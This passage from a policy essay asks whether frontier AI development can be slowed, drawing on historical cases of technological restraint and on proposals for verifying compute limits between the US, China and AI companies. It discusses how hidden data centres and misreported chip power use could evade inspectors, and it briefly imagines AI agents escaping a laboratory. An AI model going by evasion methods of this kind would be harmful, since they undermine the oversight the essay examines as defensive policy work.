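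A reasonable way to tell the two meanings apart is to ask whether a project would still be worth having if every other country slowed down. Ticino would still need translations, and Romansh speakers would still want a model that understands them, but a gigafactory meant to catch up with America would lose most of its justification. Apertus also differs from a race entry because its developers give everything away, so Singapore could build on the Swiss model within a year without either country losing anything.

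Releasing everything openly creates a problem for people who want to limit AI, because a government can withdraw a model that it runs as a service but not one that anyone can download. The Apertus team tested its models for help with weapons and medical disinformation before release, and found nothing serious enough to justify a delay. That conclusion is easy to accept at Apertus's level of capability. If a public model reached the frontier, the promise of permanent public goods could conflict with the need to stop a dangerous system from spreading. Its owners might then have to keep the weights private and offer the public a supervised service.

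Public developers can also claim that AI is inevitable. SATW writes that "AI and large language models are here to stay", and expects whole economies to depend on them as they now depend on the internet. It concludes that Swiss scientists should help to shape the technology. That is sensible, but SATW doesn't ask how dependent Switzerland wants to become, and officials who measure a public programme by its downloads have little reason to ask. Ticino, for example, could still decide that human translators should handle asylum papers, whoever built the model.

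## Have societies turned down powerful technologies before?

People who call AI unstoppable often assume that if a technology is useful enough, somebody always builds it. One good counterexample would disprove that. But anyone hoping to slow AI also needs to know who wanted the technology in that example, who stopped it, how, for how long, and what people gave up as a result.

The kind of restraint also matters. A delay postpones use of the technology, while a limitation keeps it from some users or some uses. Permanent refusal is much rarer, and nobody can be sure a refusal is permanent until a very long time has passed.

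### Recombinant DNA

Around 1970, biologists were learning to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can make human cells cancerous. Microbiologists urged Berg to stop, and in early 1972 he did. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that many people in the field had trained as biochemists and didn't know the usual precautions against infecting themselves.

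In their July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signers admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the recombinant DNA method and so had the most to lose from a halt.

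Other organizations made the request harder to ignore. At least one supplier of the enzymes that cut DNA shipped them with a notice against using them for the deferred experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the work, a year after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health funded most of this research and could withdraw its money.

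In February 1975, 153 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Some were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become permanent. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when somebody suggested ranking the experiments by risk and setting stricter precautions for the riskier ones. The official guidelines followed in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

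Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed" and that millions of experiments over the next twenty years caused no documented harm to public health. Nobody could have fully checked the first claim, because the Soviet Union was expanding its secret biological laboratories at the time. Still, no violation came to light, even though the scientists were competing for some of the biggest discoveries in biology.

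The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting also limited discussion to how scientists should do the research, not whether they should do it. In 1976, a year after the meeting, Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. The moratorium is good evidence that competitors can agree to a short delay, but weak evidence that they would accept one lasting years.

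### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and many countries later made it a crime to create a cloned baby. United Nations members could not agree on a binding treaty, because some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. A few doctors promised to clone people anyway. In 2002 a company run by a religious sect claimed to have succeeded but never produced any evidence.

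Human reproductive cloning is among the technologies that societies have come closest to refusing permanently, but few people wanted it much. It was also very dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. When Chinese researchers cloned macaques two decades later, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Trying this with people would probably cause many miscarriages, and most infertile couples have better ways to have a child. Society has lost little from the ban so far, but the ban will be harder to maintain if cloning ever becomes safe.

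Editing an embryo's genes has more obvious appeal, because it might prevent an inherited disease. In 1995 Berg and Singer reported that many scientists thought nobody should attempt it without proof of benefit and complete assurance of safety. From 2012 a method called CRISPR made gene editing far cheaper and easier. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Leading scientists had called such attempts irresponsible, and Chinese guidelines forbade them, but the authorities acted only after the twins were born.

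A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later added the offence to its criminal code. In 2019 a Russian biologist said he wanted to edit embryos too, but he did not go ahead. The rules failed to stop a determined small team, but the punishment probably discouraged others from copying it.

### Nuclear weapons

Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, worried that "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them then, and nine have them today. Kennedy's warning was conditional, though people often treat it as a failed prediction.

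Such warnings may have helped to prevent what they described. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that officials expected civilian reactors to lead to the spread of nuclear weapons, so they watched reactor programmes closely and made sanctions more costly for the countries running them. It calls the original fear partly a "self-defeating prophecy".

Many countries have given up on acquiring nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired usable weapons. About two thirds of the countries that considered the bomb therefore never got one. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. A lack of money or knowledge can't explain all of this. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that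 even countries of modest means, such as North Korea and Pakistan, built the bomb.

According to *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015), the United States used treaties, promises to defend its allies, sanctions and preventive military action to keep both friends and enemies from getting nuclear weapons. Some of these efforts were very costly. American leaders justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

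The countries that led in nuclear technology did not turn it down. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites one researcher's lesson for AI, which is that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. The two superpowers went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. More than 100 countries have joined or are joining a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear powers is among them.

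Non-proliferation has mostly restrained latecomers, under pressure from countries that already had the bomb. Slowing frontier AI would require the leaders to restrain themselves, and there is much less nuclear precedent for that. The leading nuclear powers did accept some limits on warhead numbers and testing, but these are weakening. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and estimates that the world still has 12,187 warheads.

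### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

By the early 1990s, armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against them. A Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser for sale when governments agreed in 1995 to a treaty that forbids countries to use such weapons or transfer them to anyone. The Pentagon dropped a rifle-mounted laser that same year.

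The treaty banning blinding laser weapons is an example of governments banning a weapon before armies had used it widely, but this weapon was easy to do without. Armies could still shoot enemy soldiers, and they had a strong interest in protecting their own soldiers' eyes. The treaty also allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a treaty can fail when nobody can check compliance. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had little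 idea of the programme's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Soviet researchers also used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, a kind of experiment that Berg's group had asked scientists to put off.

Germ weapons programs are harder to detect than the use of blinding lasers, which leaves injured soldiers whom doctors can examine. A germ weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, and the convention provided no routine inspections. Many Soviet scientists also believed that the Americans were still cheating. As in the race game, a country that expects its rival to break an agreement has less reason to keep it. The United States could safely give up biological weapons on its own because it had nuclear ones.

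### Supersonic airliners and modified crops

In June 1963 Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, largely because Britain and France were already developing Concorde. Supporters said America would otherwise lose its lead in aviation. Opponents objected to the cost and to sonic booms, the loud bangs that supersonic aircraft make along their whole route. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by setting off 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City. More than a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them.

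Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion on it, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land. Britain and France continued with Concorde, but it went only to their national airlines and stopped flying in 2003. The Soviet Union carried passengers on its version for seven months. Meanwhile, American manufacturers dominated the airliner market with slower jets.

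Congress's decision to abandon supersonic airliners is a good counterexample to the claim that a country always suffers by leaving a technological race. But the planes burned too much fuel to make money, so Congress gave up much less than their supporters believed. Companies are now trying again with quieter designs, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, which had lasted for more than fifty years.

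Genetically modified crops had much better commercial prospects. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996 and now use them for more than 90 per cent of their maize, soybeans and cotton. In Europe, environmental groups, supermarkets and a public that had just lived through mad cow disease opposed the crops. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case against this delay in 2006. Since 2015, however, EU governments have been able to ban farmers from growing the crops without proving that they are harmful, and more than half have done so.

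But Europe still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soy products a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed its animals. These imports let it benefit from crops it has mostly refused to grow, which has kept down the cost of its decision. In December 2025, EU negotiators also agreed to exempt many gene-edited crops from the old rules. Europe's example shows that a large, rich region can decline a profitable technology for decades while a rival adopts it, but not that it can stop the technology elsewhere.

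Governments can also restrict a technology after people have adopted it. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) gives the example of phones in American schools. People had come to regard phones as a fact of life, but some school districts banned them because of evidence that they harmed teenagers' mental health. The bans limited where children could use phones but didn't stop companies from making them.

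### Why people give up valuable technologies

Some of these technologies were never very tempting. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for harder cases, in which people had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back because of risks to others or ethical concerns. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them:

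- Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth as much, but scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
- Nuclear power could have replaced much of the coal that countries burned. Regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive, and Italy banned them.
- Human challenge trials deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines already had approval.

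AI Impacts thinks social norms were much of the reason societies turned technologies down, especially when regulators enforced those norms. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Restricting a technology's use can also hold back its development. Nuclear reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them, until around 1970, when opposition and regulation cut construction and companies lost the chance to learn from building more. Nuclear power then stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build it.

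The same record supports accelerationists' warnings that delay does harm. AI Impacts considers public support for the current system of nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken", and delaying a vaccine means more deaths. These cases show that societies can hold back useful technologies, but not that they choose the right ones to hold back.

It is also unclear how strong the incentive was in these cases. No company could charge everyone who would have breathed cleaner air, and Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest weakness in its evidence. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so they have a much stronger reason to continue.

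### When restraint breaks down

England once tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) recounts that people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government gave up and repealed the bans. The paper finds no convincing evidence that governments could have done much more than delay earlier transformations of production. It concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but that nobody should be confident it will delay them for several decades.

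That is a serious objection to a permanent ban, because none of the successful cases involved a technology that promised to multiply a country's output. It matters less for a two-year pause. England was also trying to keep machines from foreigners while using them itself, which gave every other country a reason to break the rules.

Restraint is especially hard to maintain when a technology becomes easy to copy. The US government used to treat strong encryption software as a weapon and restrict its export. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program, which soon spread abroad, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. CRISPR similarly made it possible for a small team to edit embryos.

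But countries sometimes hold back from a technology even after it becomes cheaper. Great Decisions (2026), a foreign policy guide, describes nuclear technology as relatively cheap and easy today, yet most countries still forgo nuclear weapons because they feel safer inside the non-proliferation system than outside it. If a large accident convinced governments that racing to build AI made them less safe, they might hold back for the same reason.

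### The problem of hand-picked cases

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, describes many more cases of restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), from weather weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. He has also compiled a list of about 160 possible cases, though he says many need much more study. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that countries built far better than the ones they abandoned.

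That is plausible, but researchers looking for restraint may also overcount it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars were more masculine. Heavy batteries and short range probably mattered at least as much. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, although historians have since shown that Japanese villages kept many guns, often to drive animals away from crops. Other technologies on his list may simply not have worked well enough.

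Lists of simultaneous inventions have the opposite bias, because they leave out whatever nobody built. A fairer test would take all the technologies that experts in, say, 1960 considered feasible and valuable, then find out what happened to each. Without such a count, these histories can't show how often restraint works. Even AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists genetically modified crops and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that its researchers have not investigated. The histories can disprove the claim that powerful technologies always get built, and they can suggest what makes restraint easier.

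### How frontier AI compares

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and some would change with the date.

| Case and outcome | Capable actors | Visibility | Military value | Commercial value | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 (short delay) | Dozens of laboratories | Low | Possible | High, but years away | Other experiments |
| Human cloning (refused so far) | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | None | Low | Fertility treatment, adoption |
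| Nuclear weapons (limited to nine states) | Dozens of states | High | Very high | None | Protection by an ally |
| Blinding lasers (refused so far) | Several armies | High once used | Modest | Low | Ordinary weapons |
| Supersonic airliners (limited) | A few governments | Very high | Low | Lower than expected | Slower jets |
| Modified crops in Europe (limited) | A few seed companies | Fairly high | None | High | Ordinary crops, imports |
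| Soviet biological weapons (restraint failed) | Many states | Low | Disputed | None | Nuclear weapons |
| Gene-edited babies (restraint failed at least once) | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | None | Potentially high | Embryo screening |
| Frontier AI | Perhaps a dozen companies, mostly in two countries | High for data centres, low for what they run | High | Very high | Existing and specialised models, for many uses |

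The main difficulty is that frontier AI has high military and commercial value, and none of the technologies that societies successfully restrained had both. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, the reward was uncertain, and developers had nothing to sell along the way. AI developers, by contrast, can sell almost every new model.

AI looks more promising on the number of capable actors, at least for now. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes AI development as spread across tens of firms and countries, but far fewer companies can train the most capable models. Their data centres are also much harder to hide than a fertility clinic's laboratory. But AI Impacts points out that while anyone can recognise a nuclear power plant under construction, a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine.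 It would matter greatly to any international agreement whether inspectors could tell the difference.

Whether a technology has a substitute depends on what people want it for. A hospital can do a lot with existing AI models, much as airlines could make do with slower jets. But a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance has no obvious alternative, unless it can trust its rivals not to build it either.

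The precedents support a short delay, or limits on particular uses and in particular places, much more strongly than a permanent worldwide refusal. AI might also require a stricter standard of success. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and the non-proliferation system has lasted even though nine countries have nuclear weapons. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, as AI Impacts warns, even one exception could be too many.

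## Could rival states and companies slow down together?

The strongest remaining argument for inevitability is that, although people can hold back a technology and many of those building AI would like to, none of them can do so alone because the others would carry on. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that after Amodei's September call for a slower pace, no leading company was willing to slow down by itself. OpenAI had in fact paused some training the month before, but no company has yet held back long enough to lose its position.

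The argument fails if rivals can slow down together. In the race game, restraint makes sense once each side is confident enough that the other will hold back too. For governments, that confidence depends on what the other country wants and how easily it could cheat. Competition law is a further obstacle for companies.

### How far China trails

The common estimate that China's best models are about seven months behind American ones depends on which tests people use. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than them and, by some measures, just as capable. Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones. If an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a seven-month gap between public models means an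 11-month gap between the best models each side has.

China trails much further in computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or about 6 per cent. The true share could be higher, since Epoch AI could not identify the owners of many other chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe how Chinese developers are working around the shortage. The shortage slows them down, but it also gives them practice at getting more out of each chip, which would help them get around a limit on computing.

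### What Beijing wants from AI

Analysts disagree about whether China's government is pursuing AGI or mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan, which targets over 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030, supports the second view. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, calls China's approach pragmatic and focused on the economy. But the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they are aiming for AGI, and in 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to take the development of general AI seriously.

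Both descriptions could be accurate, with the Chinese state paying mostly for AI adoption while some companies try to build AGI. A government that mainly wants better factories could give up superintelligence without losing much. But more capable general models are useful in factories too, so China would still lose something under a limit strict enough to stop the next generation of models.

Chinese rules already require developers to test public AI services before release and to label AI-generated content. Much of that testing concerns politically sensitive material, but officials have begun to address other dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in September 2026 the country's AI regulator warned about loss of control and biological risks. A standards committee also published the third version of its AI safety framework.

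The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects encouraging statements by Chinese leaders. The institute wants an international halt, so it had reason to look for them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. China wants the United Nations at the centre of that framework, and has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Some of the most worried scientists have access to officials. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the leading figures in China's AI safety institute include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

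Other evidence is less encouraging. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked losing control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also uneven. None of the official statements MIRI collected commits China to slowing its own developers.

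### Beijing's reply and the September summit

Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing AI development globally would eventually need China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Beijing responded mostly to the request about chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the commerce ministry calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's help while trying to widen America's lead. The foreign ministry was milder, condemning "fearmongering" and saying that all parties should work together.

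The complaint has some force. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. One possible answer is a trade in which China accepts inspections in return for more chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments would have less need for sweeping bans if they could check how buyers use exported chips.

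Less than two weeks after these exchanges, Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name doesn't mean that the two sides agreed to discuss superintelligence, because the Chinese text refers only to AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

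The United States and China held talks in May 2024 and launched a dialogue in May 2026. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a new dialogue had begun. None of these announcements mentions a limit on what either country may build. The incident channel could still be valuable. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, officials could use it to explain that the attack was an accident before anyone retaliated.

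### What inspectors would count

An ideal agreement would ban dangerous AI directly, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write a rule that inspectors could apply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes checking that nobody uses AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would monitor all chips except those too weak for such runs, such as the ones in home computers.

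People disagree widely about which training runs count as large. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements, whose bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would have outlawed Apertus, Switzerland's modest public model, while the loosest, which include Aguirre's, would allow nearly 150 times the computation used to train it.

New chips would be the easiest to track. TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

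### Finding hidden data centres

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owner but located only 15 per cent of the total in particular buildings, partly because it looked just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Cooling equipment is the best clue to a hidden data centre. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that drew less.

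The table combines these findings with Aguirre's estimate that 1,000 H100s perform 10^18 operations a second. Real training runs would take longer because chips rarely run at full speed.

| Hidden site (H100 equivalents) | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
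| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small site | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a supermarket's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Something like a shipping container | 4 months | 317 years |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^27 operations, but not one of 10^24. A limit of 10^26 would be borderline, because a site with 10,000 chips could reach it in about four months.

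These estimates assume nobody disguises the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. They also warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A secret project would also need engineers, any of whom could reveal it.

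### Checking the chips that inspectors know about

Inspectors would also have to make sure that a registered data centre was doing only what its owner declared. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers
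- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

These methods can support each other. For example, a developer could save copies of its model during training, and inspectors could rerun the training between two copies on a computer they trust. If the result matches, the developer probably did the training it declared. Power readings could then help show whether the chips had also done other work.

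But power readings alone reveal little. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the kind of numbers it handles and with other settings its owner controls. If an operation can use either 2 or 3 units of energy, an owner who declares 100 operations and uses 300 units might be honest, or might have run 150 operations at 2 units each and hidden 50 of them. In experiments on an older Nvidia chip, the researchers found that an owner could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. Under much stricter conditions, including reruns of the declared work, they reduced the upper limit on hidden work to about 6 per cent.

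Baker and colleagues think all six methods could eventually work, but developers have not yet built or properly tested much of the hardware. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that threatens its own scientists.

A complete halt would be easier to verify than a slower pace, because the easiest thing for inspectors to check is whether a data centre is switched off. But switching off data centres would also end services that people already use. Under an agreement to slow down, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips.

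### Efficiency and small-scale research

A limit on large training runs would leave researchers free to look for better methods on small machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 GPUs provide. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

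Each efficiency gain would make hidden projects easier. Suppose a dangerous model requires 100,000 chips today. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, 10,000 chips could train it in the same time after about 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that developers catching up with an existing capability gain 16-fold to 60-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to between seven and ten months. A reader on the forum LessWrong objects that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, that were unusually wasteful and so easy to improve on. That seems a fair criticism of the estimate as a measure of progress at the frontier, but someone copying a wasteful model would still benefit from those efficiency gains.

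An agreement could slow these gains too, since researchers need large clusters to test many of their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in computing. They find that AI capabilities grow in proportion to computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of capabilities. Their model excludes the possibility of AI systems continuing to improve themselves without more computing power, which is one of the main dangers a slowdown is meant to prevent.

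Even if factories stopped making AI chips, developers could use the millions they already have for experiments, reinforcement learning and AI systems that do research. Scher therefore considers restrictions on research itself, and lists 28 ways to check compliance, from code reviews to sting operations. One is to station inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States has done at nuclear plants since 1978. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is few enough to monitor. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. The ban would also require governments to watch scientists in ways that many people would find intolerable, and automated researchers would be harder to find than human ones.

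### How companies could check each other

Companies in one country could start with much simpler checks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log everything its chips do, sort the work into categories and publish the totals every two weeks or so. An outside auditor would check the totals. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66 per cent of its computing to make AI more capable. A company that is slowing down uses 20 per cent for this and most of the rest to serve customers.

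Dean and Larsen admit that their basic version would be too easy to cheat, but think that extra checks could cut the error to about 6 per cent. An agreement would also have to limit the total amount of computing used for new capabilities, as well as the percentage. If a company cut the share from 66 to 20 per cent while tripling its number of chips, it would still use about nine tenths as much computing for new capabilities as before.

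In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to go below a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

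Confidentiality is a problem even when a company invites evaluators in. The evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but without the evidence, rivals have to take METR's word for much of what it found. Chinese and American inspectors would trust each other far less.

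### Competition law and companies that refuse

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and safety is a weak defense. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that the ban protected the public from dangerous construction. The court ruled that companies cannot justify such agreements by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Judges have good reason to be strict. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled the case.

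Companies run less antitrust risk when they lobby together for a law, or when each sets its own limit without consulting the others. Pachocki's proposal that laboratories adopt limits individually would therefore be safer than a signed agreement, though a court might still suspect an agreement if rivals worked out the limits together. Governments can also protect companies that coordinate. During the covid pandemic, US officials used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under government supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims. A similar arrangement for AI could let companies discuss safety limits but not prices or customers.

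An exemption would allow companies to cooperate but wouldn't require them to. Suppose a company four months behind the leaders refuses to join. If the leaders halve their pace and that company continues at full speed, it will catch up in eight months, or longer if it had been copying them. This is a practical worry because Zuckerberg opposes coordinated pacing and Meta has enough money to continue alone.

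A government could prevent this by backing a voluntary agreement with a law that applies to every large developer, including those that refuse to sign. The government could demand records, punish false reports and stop a forbidden training run. Executives could also tell investors that they were legally required to comply. According to Geo News, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all think rules set by the industry alone would not be enough.

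An American law wouldn't bind developers in China, but countries that control key supplies can press others to join an agreement. The 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The countries that control the chip supply chain could likewise limit access to new chips to countries that join an AI agreement. China would probably see this as another attempt to contain it unless it had helped write the terms.

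### What evidence should change people's minds

People who think coordination is impossible should be willing to test that view. The United States and China could each open one data centre to the other's inspectors, secretly run some forbidden work there, and see whether the inspectors noticed. If the inspectors caught most of it without learning commercial secrets, doubters would have much less reason to say that nobody can verify an agreement. Chinese officials who suspect a plot to hold their country back would need different evidence, such as an American offer to supply more chips under inspection.

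Advocates of coordination should accept that some results would weaken their case. Inspectors might keep missing forbidden work, or an intelligence agency might find 100,000 undeclared chips in a country that claimed to have declared them all. The most damaging result would be a developer matching the most advanced AI systems with a few hundred chips, because no known method could reliably find a site that small.

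Neither side has much evidence of this kind yet. Governments can say friendly things at a summit without committing to anything. Beijing's angry reply to Amodei was about a plan that would keep China short of chips, so it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits.

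## Do inevitability claims narrow what lawmakers consider?

A legislator who believes that nobody can slow AI has little reason to find out whether rivals could agree to slow it. Critics think US senators gave up on restraining AI because companies told them it was unstoppable. It is easy to find senators and executives saying similar things, but much harder to show that the executives changed what the senators were willing to consider.

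### Six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer this question. It examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings produced about 15 hours of testimony on subjects from general principles to journalism and election deepfakes.

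Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The paper counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but its own list has 21 witnesses. It classifies eight of them as technology industry only, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's Brad Smith. Three more combined industry work with research, and two had left the industry. The industry's share is therefore 38 per cent if only the first group counts and 62 per cent if all three do. The higher figure includes Helen Toner and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI, who warned senators about companies like it. Still, no witness represented a trade union.

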